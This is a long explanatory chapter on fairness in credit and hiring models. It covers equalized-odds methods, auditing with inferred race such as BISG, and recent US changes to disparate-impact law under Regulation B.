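Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use a formula for the most accurate cut-offs under equal opportunity. Let $r$ be a person's chance of repaying, and let $w_a$ be the share of all applicants who are repayers in group $a$. Approving the person instead of declining them changes the expected number of correct decisions by $r-(1-r)$, or $2r-1$, and raises the group's true positive rate in proportion to $r/w_a$. If $\lambda$ is the price the lender puts on the gap,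 and group 0 is the one with the higher true positive rate, the cut-offs are

$$t_0 = \frac{1}{2-\lambda/w_0}, \qquad t_1 = \frac{1}{2+\lambda/w_1}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, both equal one half. Raising $\lambda$ makes the test stricter for group 0 and easier for group 1.

In the savings example, the gap closes when group 0's cut-off reaches 0.8 and group 1's has fallen to 0.31. Group 0's savers are then exactly at their cut-off, and the lender approves 70% of them. The lender has to choose them at random after all, because the score has only two values. People in group 1 without savings score 0.2, so they still don't qualify. The true positive rate is 63% in both groups, and accuracy falls to 74%, a smaller drop than under equalized odds. But group 1 gains nothing, because the lender meets the standard entirely by approving fewer people in group 0.

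Hardt and colleagues also proved that post-processing the best possible score gives the best possible predictor that satisfies equalized odds. A lender never has that score, so they bounded the extra loss from using a worse one. Let $d$ be the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and cut-offs, between the share of people above the cut-off under the lender's score and under the best possible score. If the loss from each error is at most 1, the average loss from the corrected decisions is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ higher than that of the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. A $d$ of 0.01 adds at most about 0.028. The best possible score uses the protected attribute as well as the features, so a lender that dropped the attribute before training may have a poorer score to correct.

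### Five lending rules for the same credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on the 2003 credit scores described earlier, for Asian, Hispanic, Black and white borrowers. They counted a person as defaulting if any account fell at least 90 days behind in the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a loan breaks even when the chance of default is 18%, which makes a bad loan about 4.6 times as costly as turning down a good one. Then they worked out the most profitable cut-offs under five rules.

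| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Black applicants who would not default |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% | Much less likely to qualify than others who would not default |
| One race-blind cut-off | 99.3% | Much less likely to qualify |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | As likely to qualify as others |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | As likely to qualify, but slightly less than under equal opportunity |
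| Demographic parity | 69.8% | More likely to qualify than others |

Ignoring race cost the lender less than 1% of its profit but did little for creditworthy Black applicants. Equalized odds cost the lender almost three times as much profit as equal opportunity. Equal opportunity lets the lender use the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds rules this out because it would make loans harder to get for white defaulters than for minority defaulters. Equalized odds also made lending more conservative, so people in every group who would have repaid had slightly more trouble getting a loan.

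These percentages illustrate the method but are a poor guide to what a lender would lose today. The data are more than 20 years old, and Hardt and colleagues chose a broad definition of default because its higher rate shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. They estimate that an 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to about a 2% chance on an individual new loan.

### Post-processing in practice

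Randomized decisions are hard to defend to the people who receive them, because two applicants from the same group with identical files can get different answers. *Attainability and Optimality* raises this concern about high-stakes decisions, and warns that people might use a randomized system in ways that make its results deterministic again. For instance, a loan officer could rerun an application until the software approved it.

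Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, discovered the randomness by accident. Identical runs of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available post-processing tool, gave different results because the tool draws its own random numbers and Narla had not fixed the seed.

The study applied the tool to eight evaluations in areas such as lending, criminal justice and health care. The tool helped in 9 of 14 cases where the initial gap in selection rates exceeded 20 percentage points, but made things worse in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was under 5 points. A model that is already close to equal has little room to improve and can easily get worse. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the cut-offs on data that the model had not seen in training. This suggests that those failures came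 from estimating cut-offs on too few people or on overly optimistic predictions, rather than from the method itself.

Newer versions try to change as few decisions as possible. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first use the groups' ROC curves to choose target error rates, then look for the mixture of cut-offs that reaches them with the fewest changes. On COMPAS and census income data, they came close to demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values at the same time, with a small loss of accuracy. The impossibility theorems rule out meeting all three criteria exactly on such data, but they allow approximate solutions.

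Post-processing also works well with poor training data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic records with noise added to protect privacy. Adjusting the predictions afterwards reduced disparities most reliably, and the equalized-odds version performed similarly at every privacy level. A variant designed to preserve calibration was the most erratic.

### Building the constraint into training

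Instead of correcting a finished model, a developer can make unequal error rates costly during training. The training procedure then minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the gap matters. An error rate jumps whenever someone crosses the cut-off, which makes it hard to optimize, so developers usually substitute a smooth measure based on the model's scores. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* uses conditional mutual information:

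$$I(\hat{Y};A \mid Y) = \sum_y P(y)\sum_a P(a \mid y)\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\hat{Y} \mid y,a)\,\|\,P(\hat{Y} \mid y)\big).$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the predictions for one group differ from those for everyone with the same outcome. The whole sum is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, and it works for any number of groups and outcomes. One experiment used 20 occupations and nine racial groups.

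Training with a penalty requires group records, but the finished model can still be blind to the protected attribute. This is the method's main attraction for a developer who can't use the attribute in decisions. However, a blind model can treat groups differently only by using features that distinguish them. In the savings example, a lender that sees only applicants' savings can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring savings, which lowers its accuracy to 50%.

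Now suppose the lender also knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south, with 80% of group 0 in the north and 80% of group 1 in the south. Within each group, address is unrelated to savings or repayment, so an ordinary model would ignore it, but a model trained for equalized odds would use it. The most accurate blind rule that equalizes odds approves every saver in the south, 69% of savers in the north, and 31% of southerners who have no savings. The true positive rate is then 68% in both groups, the false positive rate is 32%, and accuracy is 68%, not far below the 71% the lender could reach by using group openly.

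The correction hurts some applicants because of where they live. The original model would have approved all 60 of group 1's savers in the north, but the corrected one rejects about 19 of them. Some members of group 0 get loans without savings because they live in the south. If a compliance officer removed zip code because it is a proxy, the lender would lose its only way to equalize error rates without using group directly.

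### Reordering people by proxies

Lipton and colleagues show that for any given selection rates, the most accurate policy picks the people with the highest estimated chance of success within each group, which means using group-specific cut-offs. Group-specific cut-offs are also the most accurate way to equalize false positive rates. A blind model, which doesn't use group membership to make decisions, can match this policy only if its features completely reveal each person's group. Otherwise, to reach the same selection rates, it has to reorder people within a group by how much they resemble the other group. In the paper's simulated hiring example, the weight on hair length lowered accuracy from 96% to 74%.

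Lipton and colleagues also tested this approach on real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a model with a constraint on selection rates but without gender as an input. In the test data, it rejected 43 applicants whom an unconstrained model admitted. Five of them were women whose other features, such as country and academic interests, looked more typical of men.

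The constraint raised women's predicted admission rate from 71.4% to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with less than one percentage point more error. The other features predicted gender poorly (an AUC of 0.59), so a model that did not take gender as an input had little information it could use to narrow the gap.

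A more powerful model can infer a protected attribute from its other inputs. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to label face photographs, for example as smiling or attractive, with a penalty for unequal selection rates. The networks never received the protected attribute as an input. The researchers then tried to predict it from each network's last internal layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to predict. In one combination, the accuracy of predicting gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

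To see whether the networks used this information, they built another network that explicitly predicted gender and adjusted its decisions accordingly. Its decisions matched the penalized network's about as closely as a retrained copy's would. For the fairest version of the "attractive" model, replacing a person's perceived gender changed about 30% of decisions, compared with 7% from retraining alone. These networks aimed at demographic parity, so the numbers don't carry over to equalized odds, but the mechanism probably does, for the reason explained in the north and south example.

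### Reweighting the training data

Another method leaves the training procedure unchanged but gives some records more weight. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, weight the data so that positive and negative outcomes have equal total weight within each group. On eight datasets, this made error rates considerably more equal, with little loss of accuracy.

But they prove something weaker, that the weighting brings a smoothed version of the "average odds difference" to zero in the training data. This measure averages the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, it is zero for the first aptitude test, where the true positive rate was 30 points lower in group 1 and the false positive rate 30 points higher. Both groups already had equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, so reweighting wouldn't change anything.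 In the savings example, reweighting would change the scores but not the decisions, since savers would still score above one half and everyone else below it.

### When equal error rates are possible at all

A deterministic rule gives the same answer to everyone with the same features and group. The savings example has four kinds of applicants, savers and non-savers in each group, and therefore 16 deterministic rules. Only two of them, approving everyone and approving no one, satisfy equalized odds. The problem extends beyond this example, because deterministic rules meet the condition in *Attainability and Optimality*, described earlier, only in special cases.

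Randomizing some predictions can equalize error rates and still leave a useful test, provided that the original prediction carries some information about the outcome in every group. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an extreme case where this condition fails. Suppose one test is right 75% of the time for everyone, while another is always right for group 0 and no better than a coin toss for group 1. If the groups are the same size and half of each would do well, both tests have an average accuracy of 75%. Requiring equalized odds leaves the first test's accuracy at 75% but makes the second test useless, because the employer has to make its predictions for group 0 no better than a coin toss too.

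*Attainability and Optimality* also proves that adding a constraint during training can do at least as well as post-processing a yes-or-no prediction, because such a prediction discards information. For example, an employer that must reject some of the people its model approved would rather drop those who barely passed, but with only a yes or no for each person, it must choose at random. This doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues, whose optimality result starts from the full score. In the paper's experiments, post-processing came closest to equalized odds but didn't have the lowest error.

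### How much accuracy it costs

A developer who doesn't need exact equality can trade some of it for accuracy. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* studies the best possible trade, using mutual information to measure both how informative the predictions are and how far they violate equalized odds. A lender with two models can choose between them by a weighted coin toss that it discloses, and so reach any combination of informativeness and violation on the straight line between them. The frontier of best combinations therefore never falls below such a line, which means that each further step of equal size towards equalized odds loses at least as much information as the one before it.

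The trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds varies a lot between datasets. On bank marketing data, the models could remove most of the violation with little loss of accuracy, but removing the rest greatly reduced accuracy. On Adult and COMPAS, accuracy fell gradually as the violation shrank. Conditional mutual information, the measure of violation used here, shrinks roughly with the square of the gap in error rates, so a model with a near-perfect score can still have error rates a few percentage points apart.

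In some experiments, narrowing the gap in error rates caused almost no increase in overall error. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), a penalty cut the gap in true positive rates from 12.7 percentage points to 0.15, while the model's cost-weighted error moved from 0.0401 to 0.0399. A logistic regression narrowed the gap to about half a point with little increase in error, but stronger penalties raised its error noticeably. Both results concern equal opportunity, which does not constrain false positive rates. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) found that fairness constraints usually lowered accuracy, but equalized odds sometimes raised it on the Adult dataset, particularly with training-time methods.

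A gain like that would be impossible if the original model were already as accurate as it could be. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that the usual argument for a trade-off assumes nobody can improve predictions for the worst-served group, so the only way to equalize errors is to make more of them for other groups. But real models often leave room for improvement, and the study cites cases where researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. Sharma and colleagues estimate how far a given model is from the best achievable combination of accuracy and fairness, using only each person's group and estimated chance of a good outcome.

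### What each method needs to know about group membership

| Method | To build it | To make each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific cut-offs | Totals by group, outcome and score | The person's group |
| Cut-offs based on inferred group | Each person's group in the training data | Nothing, because the model infers the group |
| Penalty or constraint in training | Each person's group in the training data | Nothing, if the model is blind |
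| Reweighting | Each person's group in the training data | Nothing in principle, though Yu and colleagues' models also take the group as an input |

Post-processing needs the least information to set up. An organisation could calculate its cut-offs from totals alone, without giving the model's developers anyone's individual record. But it needs the most information in use, because someone has to know each applicant's group at decision time, and the law may forbid acting on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that blind forms of post-processing also exist. Lohaus and colleagues' network, which explicitly predicts gender, works this way for demographic parity. Its accuracy was close to that of cut-offs based on recorded gender, but only because photographs reveal gender so well.

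Checking a blind model's error rates by group requires group records even after training. Narla points out that these rates can diverge again when a company retrains its model or starts serving different customers, even if overall accuracy stays the same. A lender that recorded its applicants' groups only once, for training, could not detect this.

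## Measuring error rates when group membership is not recorded

Many lenders and insurers have never recorded their customers' race, so they can't calculate error rates by race. Auditors often infer race from names and addresses instead. Some of those guesses are wrong, and the mistakes can make a gap in error rates look larger or smaller than it is.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

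The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Researchers developed it to study racial disparities in health care, and US financial regulators later used it in lending cases. It combines two census statistics:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname})\;P(\text{place} \mid \text{race}).$$

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to each group. The second is the share of each group's whole population that lives in that place. Dividing by the total over all groups makes the probabilities add up to one.

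Suppose a surname is equally likely to belong to a member of group 0 or group 1. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.04% of all members of group 0 and 0.01% of all members of group 1. The probability that the applicant belongs to group 0 is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.04}{0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 80\%.$$

A variant called BIFSG also uses the applicant's first name. If that name is twice as common in group 1 as in group 0, the estimate falls to 67%.

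The formula assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. Relatives often violate this assumption by sharing a surname and living near each other. The method also needs a name and address it can match to census data, so it excludes some people and gives others a cruder estimate.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the group BIFSG predicted as most probable for each voter.

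| Self-reported group | Voters | Share who got the right label | Share of people with this label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% |

Overall, 81% of the labels were right, but the method labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. Xin and colleagues report the last column as each group's accuracy, which makes the method look better at identifying Black voters than it is. An auditor who wants to know what share of a company's Black customers the method will find should use the 65% figure.

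BIFSG's mistakes also depend on where people live, because it tends to give people the label of whichever group is common around them. For every 100 Black voters in a zip code beyond what the statewide share would predict, the number of voters labeled "Black" minus the true number rose by about 22. An audit that uses these labels is therefore especially likely to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas.

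### How a probability cut-off distorts a gap

Auditors often assign a person to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it reaches a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and leave out anyone who doesn't reach the cut-off for any group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows when this method overstates or understates a gap in approval rates.

In one example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group 0 and 30 from group 1, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. An auditor who knows only addresses assigns each applicant to the group that makes up more than 50% of their neighbourhood, so all the rich neighbourhood's applicants are counted as group 0 and all the poor neighbourhood's as group 1. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for group 0 and 30% for group 1, but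 the auditor calculates 100% and 0%.

The table adds two more examples. In the second, from the same paper, the lender slightly favours group 1 within each neighbourhood. In the third, which is invented, it lends only to group 0. The last column uses an alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, which counts each person partly in each group, so someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 70% group 0 and 30% group 1.

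| Who gets a loan | True gap (points) | Gap with a 50% cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich neighbourhood: 70% of group 0, 80% of group 1. Poor neighbourhood: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| All of group 0, none of group 1 | 100 | 40 | 16 |

If all these applicants would repay, the approval rates are also true positive rates, so an audit of equalized odds would go wrong in the same way.

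The weighted estimate is exact when the lender treats neighbours alike. It understates the gap when group 0 does better than its neighbours from group 1, and overstates it when group 1 does better. The cut-off adds another error because it counts every approval in the rich neighbourhood as an approval for group 0. Both methods understate the third lender's discrimination, even though it is as blatant as possible.

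Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race. The public data contain no surnames, so the researchers inferred race from the makeup of each applicant's census tract. The cut-off method overstated racial gaps in approval, and stricter cut-offs tended to make this worse. A strict cut-off keeps only people from the most segregated areas, who are not typical of their groups. The weighted method understated the gaps.

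Weights can completely hide a difference in error rates between groups. In the first aptitude test, half of each group passed, so an auditor who had only the test results would give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to either group. The weighted true positive rate would be 75% for both groups, although the real rates are 90% and 60%. Mozannar and colleagues show that the probabilities must also depend on the outcome. Of the people who would do well, 60% of those who pass and 20% of those who fail belong to group 0. Using these figures as weights gives the correct 90% for group 0, but an auditor can't estimate them without some records of both group and outcome.

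### Inferred race in a regression

Many fairness tests, including some that insurance regulators are considering, use a regression to estimate how much more one group pays than another after accounting for permitted factors. Xin and colleagues tested what happens when the regression uses inferred race. They assigned each of the North Carolina voters the average monthly car insurance premium in their zip code for a driver of the same age and sex with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The data covered the 100 zip codes with the most voters.

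| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Expected from label mistakes alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows what would happen if mislabelled people paid the average premium for their true group. People labelled "Black" would pay $2.08 more than actual white voters, instead of $2.66, because more than a fifth of them are white. People labelled "white" would pay $0.37 more than actual white voters, because about a tenth of them are Black. The gap between the two labels would therefore be $1.71.

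The actual estimate for Black voters was $3.42, twice that figure and 29% above the true gap. Mislabelled people don't pay the average premium for their group, because zip code affects both their inferred race and the price. This is the problem in Chen and colleagues' first example. The overestimate remained after accounting for age, sex and each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, with a gap for Black voters of $1.74 using self-reported race and $2.27 using inferred race. The two estimates nearly matched for Hispanic voters and for Asian voters.

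Premiums in this study vary only with place, age and sex, so place probably distorts the results more than it would in an insurer's real prices. The study also measures price gaps, not error rates. Still, the same inferred races overstated the price gap for one group and understated it for another, so an auditor can't correct the result by assuming that the bias always runs in one direction. Xin and colleagues recommend using such tests to flag possible problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

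### Bounding the worst case

An auditor can calculate the largest possible violation of equalized odds instead of a single estimate. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) do this in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* for an organisation with two separate datasets. The first contains features and groups, and the organisation uses it to train a model that predicts the group and to measure the model's error rate. The second contains features and outcomes.

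Their bound is simplest when the guesses are wrong equally often in both directions. Let $u$ be the share of all people who are really in group 0 but get the label "group 1", and suppose the share with the opposite mistake is also $u$. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the shares of all people who have $Y=1$ and get each label. Then

$$\text{true gap in true positive rates} \;\le\; \text{measured gap} + u\left(\frac{1}{r_0}+\frac{1}{r_1}\right).$$

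The added term covers the worst case, in which everyone with a wrong group label has $Y=1$ and the model's decisions about them make the measured gap understate the true gap as much as possible. The bound for false positive rates has the same form, with $Y=0$.

Suppose $r_0$ and $r_1$ are both 25% and the measured gap is 5 percentage points. If 2% of all guesses are wrong, $u$ is 1% and the true gap is at most 13 points. If 10% are wrong, the limit rises to 45 points, which is hardly useful. BIFSG guessed wrong for 19% of the North Carolina voters.

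The bound holds only if, among people with each combination of group label and outcome, the largest share that could have the wrong group label is no more than the share the model approves or the share it declines, whichever is smaller. An auditor can check this without knowing anyone's true group, unlike the assumptions behind many other methods.

Bharti and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, using a neural network that predicted patients' sex from the images with an error rate of 2.3%. They calculated that a model for detecting abnormalities could have true positive rates for men and women that differed by at most about 10 percentage points. A correction designed to minimise the worst case lowered this limit to 6 points. A standard correction that treated the predictions as true gave a higher limit but a smaller actual gap, which an auditor without records of sex could not have measured.

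### Using a small sample of true records

Much narrower bounds are possible if the organisation knows the race of even a few people. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues assume that it has BISG probabilities for everyone and true race for a small random sample. They calculate the gap once using weights, as above, and once by fitting a straight line that relates the model's errors to the BISG probability. The second method takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1.

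The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Errors must rise or fall with the BISG probability among people of the same race, and they must differ by race in the matching direction among people with the same probability. The small sample is for checking these conditions.

In the test, models predicted who would vote in 2016 in six southern US states. Only 1,500 of 150,000 records included true race. The bounds on the gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and selection rates were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method by Nathan Kallus and co-authors, which didn't use those 1,500 records. The new bounds almost always showed which group fared worse, which the earlier ones never did because they always ran from −50 to +50 percentage points.

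Some organisations already have this combination of data, and Elzayn and colleagues give two examples. After its 2022 settlement over housing advertisements, Meta adopted a version of BISG with added privacy protection, and it has also used the survey company YouGov to ask users for their race. Researchers studying tax audits matched US taxpayers to voter files that record race.

### Training a proxy for the audit

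BISG tries to estimate each person's race, but an audit needs only totals. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022), an organisation with group records trains a proxy for others to use. The proxy gives each person a number $\hat{z}$ that stands in for $z$, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Training requires

$$\frac{E[\hat{z}\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y} \ne Y)]}{E[\hat{z}]} = \frac{E[z\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y} \ne Y)]}{E[z]}$$

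for every model that the user might build from a chosen family, such as all linear models. Here $\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y} \ne Y)$ is 1 when the model makes a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand side is the group's error rate. The proxy can meet this condition even if it is poor at guessing individuals' groups, as long as its mistakes about them balance out among the people whose outcomes the model gets wrong.

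Diana and colleagues tested the method on census survey data from New York. They trained models to predict who earns over $50,000 while keeping error rates nearly equal for people above and below 40. The models trained with the new proxy did about as well as those trained with people's real age groups. With ordinary proxies, the gap in error rates never fell below about 1 percentage point. The method failed on some other tasks, but these failures could be detected during training.

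These experiments concern the overall error rate, which can be equal across groups even when a model violates equalized odds, as in the savings example. The method extends to true and false positive rates, but the developer has to train the proxy to match those rates specifically.

### Asking people without learning their answers

An organisation can also ask people for their group in a way that protects their privacy. Mozannar and colleagues adapt an old survey technique, randomized response, for fairness audits. Each person's device might, for example, report the true group with a probability of 75% and the other group otherwise. Nobody can be sure that any single report is true, but the auditor knows how often reports are false and can correct the totals.

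Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the lender approves 900 in group 0 and 600 in group 1. We would expect the reports to give these counts.

| Reported group | Repayers | Approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 750 + 250 = 1,000 | 675 + 150 = 825 | 82.5% |
| Group 1 | 250 + 750 = 1,000 | 225 + 450 = 675 | 67.5% |

Taken at face value, the reports show a gap of 15 percentage points, half the real one. To recover the real numbers, let $a$ and $b$ be the approved repayers who truly belong to groups 0 and 1. Then

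$$0.75a + 0.25b = 825, \qquad 0.25a + 0.75b = 675.$$

The solution is $a=900$ and $b=600$. The auditor can recover the total number of repayers in each group in the same way, so the method also works when groups differ in size.

More privacy requires more data, because correcting for false reports of group membership magnifies any chance error in the measured gap. The correction doubles the error when 75% of reports are truthful and multiplies it by ten when 55% are.

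Mozannar and colleagues prove that a model that doesn't use reported group membership has exactly equal error rates across reported groups if and only if it has them across true groups. In practice, auditors measure approximate equality, and false reports make the error rates look closer to equal than they are. A model that does use reported membership can have equal error rates across reported groups and still violate equalized odds for the true groups.

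Another option is to ask people which group they belong to and let them decline. The responses give reliable error rates for checking equalized odds if the decision to answer depends only on a person's group and true outcome. The rates can be wrong if answering also depends on the model's decision. Suppose that, among people who would repay, everyone approved answers but only half of those rejected do. If two groups had true positive rates of 90% and 60%, the measured rates would be about 95% and 75%. A lender could avoid this problem by asking before it tells people its decision.

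### Correcting a model with inferred groups

After an auditor finds a gap, a developer may want to close it with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) studied the case where the records used to set up the correction contain wrong group labels, but the true group is available for each new decision. For instance, an employer might have only guessed group labels in its old records but be able to ask new applicants for their group.

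They prove that the correction can't increase the gap in either error rate under two conditions:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes about group are unrelated to the model's prediction.
- For each outcome, the share of group 0 with the wrong label and the share of group 1 with the wrong label add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is 100%.

The second condition is generous. Mistakes about 40% of each group would satisfy it.

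The correction still helps in the first aptitude test, where both error rates have 30-point gaps. If a random 25% of each group has the wrong group label, both gaps appear to be 15 points. The developer would therefore hire a random 10 in 13 of group 0's passers and 3 in 13 of its failers, a milder change than the 5 in 8 and 3 in 8 that would equalize the rates. Group 0's true positive rate falls from 90% to about 72% and its false positive rate rises from 10% to about 28%, which shrinks both gaps to 11.5 points.

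Awasthi and colleagues also tried this correction on survey data from 1,885 people, with models that predicted whether someone had used a particular drug in the past decade. They guessed each person's sex from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness, and were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the correction reduced the gap in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5 points. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points, an increase they attribute to the small sample.

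Failures were larger in experiments that deliberately broke the first condition. In the Adult census data, these experiments changed the recorded sex only of people whose income the model had predicted wrongly. Even a moderate number of such changes made the error-rate gaps much larger after correction than before it.

BISG could easily violate the same condition. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that inferring race from surnames would be fairly safe for a model that judges creditworthiness by income. But BISG also uses addresses, and a lender's model may depend on zip code or on features that vary with it. Black applicants in mostly white areas would then be more likely than other Black applicants both to be labeled white and to get a loan. A developer can't check for this without some records of true race.

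## What the law says about blind models and proxies

Discrimination and privacy law determine whether a developer may record people's race and how it may use the records. American and European law each recognise two kinds of discrimination, and a blind model can commit any of them.

In the United States, disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Fourteen state attorneys general, in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, give the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice unjustifiably harms one group. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones,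 and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it meets a legitimate need, unless a less harmful practice would meet the need as well.

The European Union's counterparts to disparate treatment and disparate impact are direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is broader than disparate treatment because it doesn't require intent, as Weerts and colleagues explain.

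| | What it covers | Can a good reason excuse it? | How a blind model can commit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Intentional or explicit different treatment | Rarely | Someone chose its features as a cover for race or sex |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral practice that harms one group more | Yes | Its decisions fall harder on one group |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Worse treatment on grounds of a characteristic, intended or not | Generally not | It uses a feature that is inseparable from the characteristic |
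| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage | Yes, if proportionate | Its decisions disadvantage one group |

None of these is the same as equalized odds. A disparate-impact claim usually starts from a gap in selection rates. In the first aptitude test, the employer hired half of each group, so there would be no gap, even though capable people in group 1 were four times as likely to be rejected. The lender that looked only at savings approved 70% of one group and 30% of the other, which could start a case. But the lender could answer that savings predict repayment equally well in both groups, and might well win despite its unequal error rates.

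Unequal error rates can still be evidence of indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more mistakes for some groups. Those mistakes could be the disadvantage that such a claim needs, but the company might reply that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe.

### Disparate impact in the United States since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws on the subject. It also withdrew presidential approval of Justice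 Department regulations that applied the doctrine to recipients of federal money, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025).

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional because it pushes institutions to rebalance outcomes by race. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, objects that the order also presses agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements already won.

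An executive order can change what federal agencies enforce, but it can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims. The doctrine had weaker protection in credit law, because the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 doesn't mention it. It appeared instead in Regulation B, which implements the act and is now the responsibility of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). For almost 50 years, the regulation referred to an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*.

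The CFPB removed the effects test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April. The regulation now states that the act does not provide for such a test. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the change took effect on July 21, 2026, and that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

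The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the two laws. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which refers to the effect of an action, while the credit act only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers property loans and has no effects language. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and that the credit act has no similar provision.

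Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report that names *Griggs* as a guide for applying the credit act. The CFPB gives the report little weight because Congress enacts statutes, not committee reports. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the act, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more had assumed without deciding that such claims were possible. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, so the CFPB's reading is plausible but not settled law.

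Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that two nonprofit fair-housing and fair-lending organisations and two consultancies sued on May 27. They argue that the rule is arbitrary and exceeds the bureau's authority, and that its acting director was invalidly appointed. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the revised regulation therefore binds lenders unless the court sets it aside, and written arguments are scheduled to start on September 29 and continue for several months.

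### Which lenders still face disparate-impact claims

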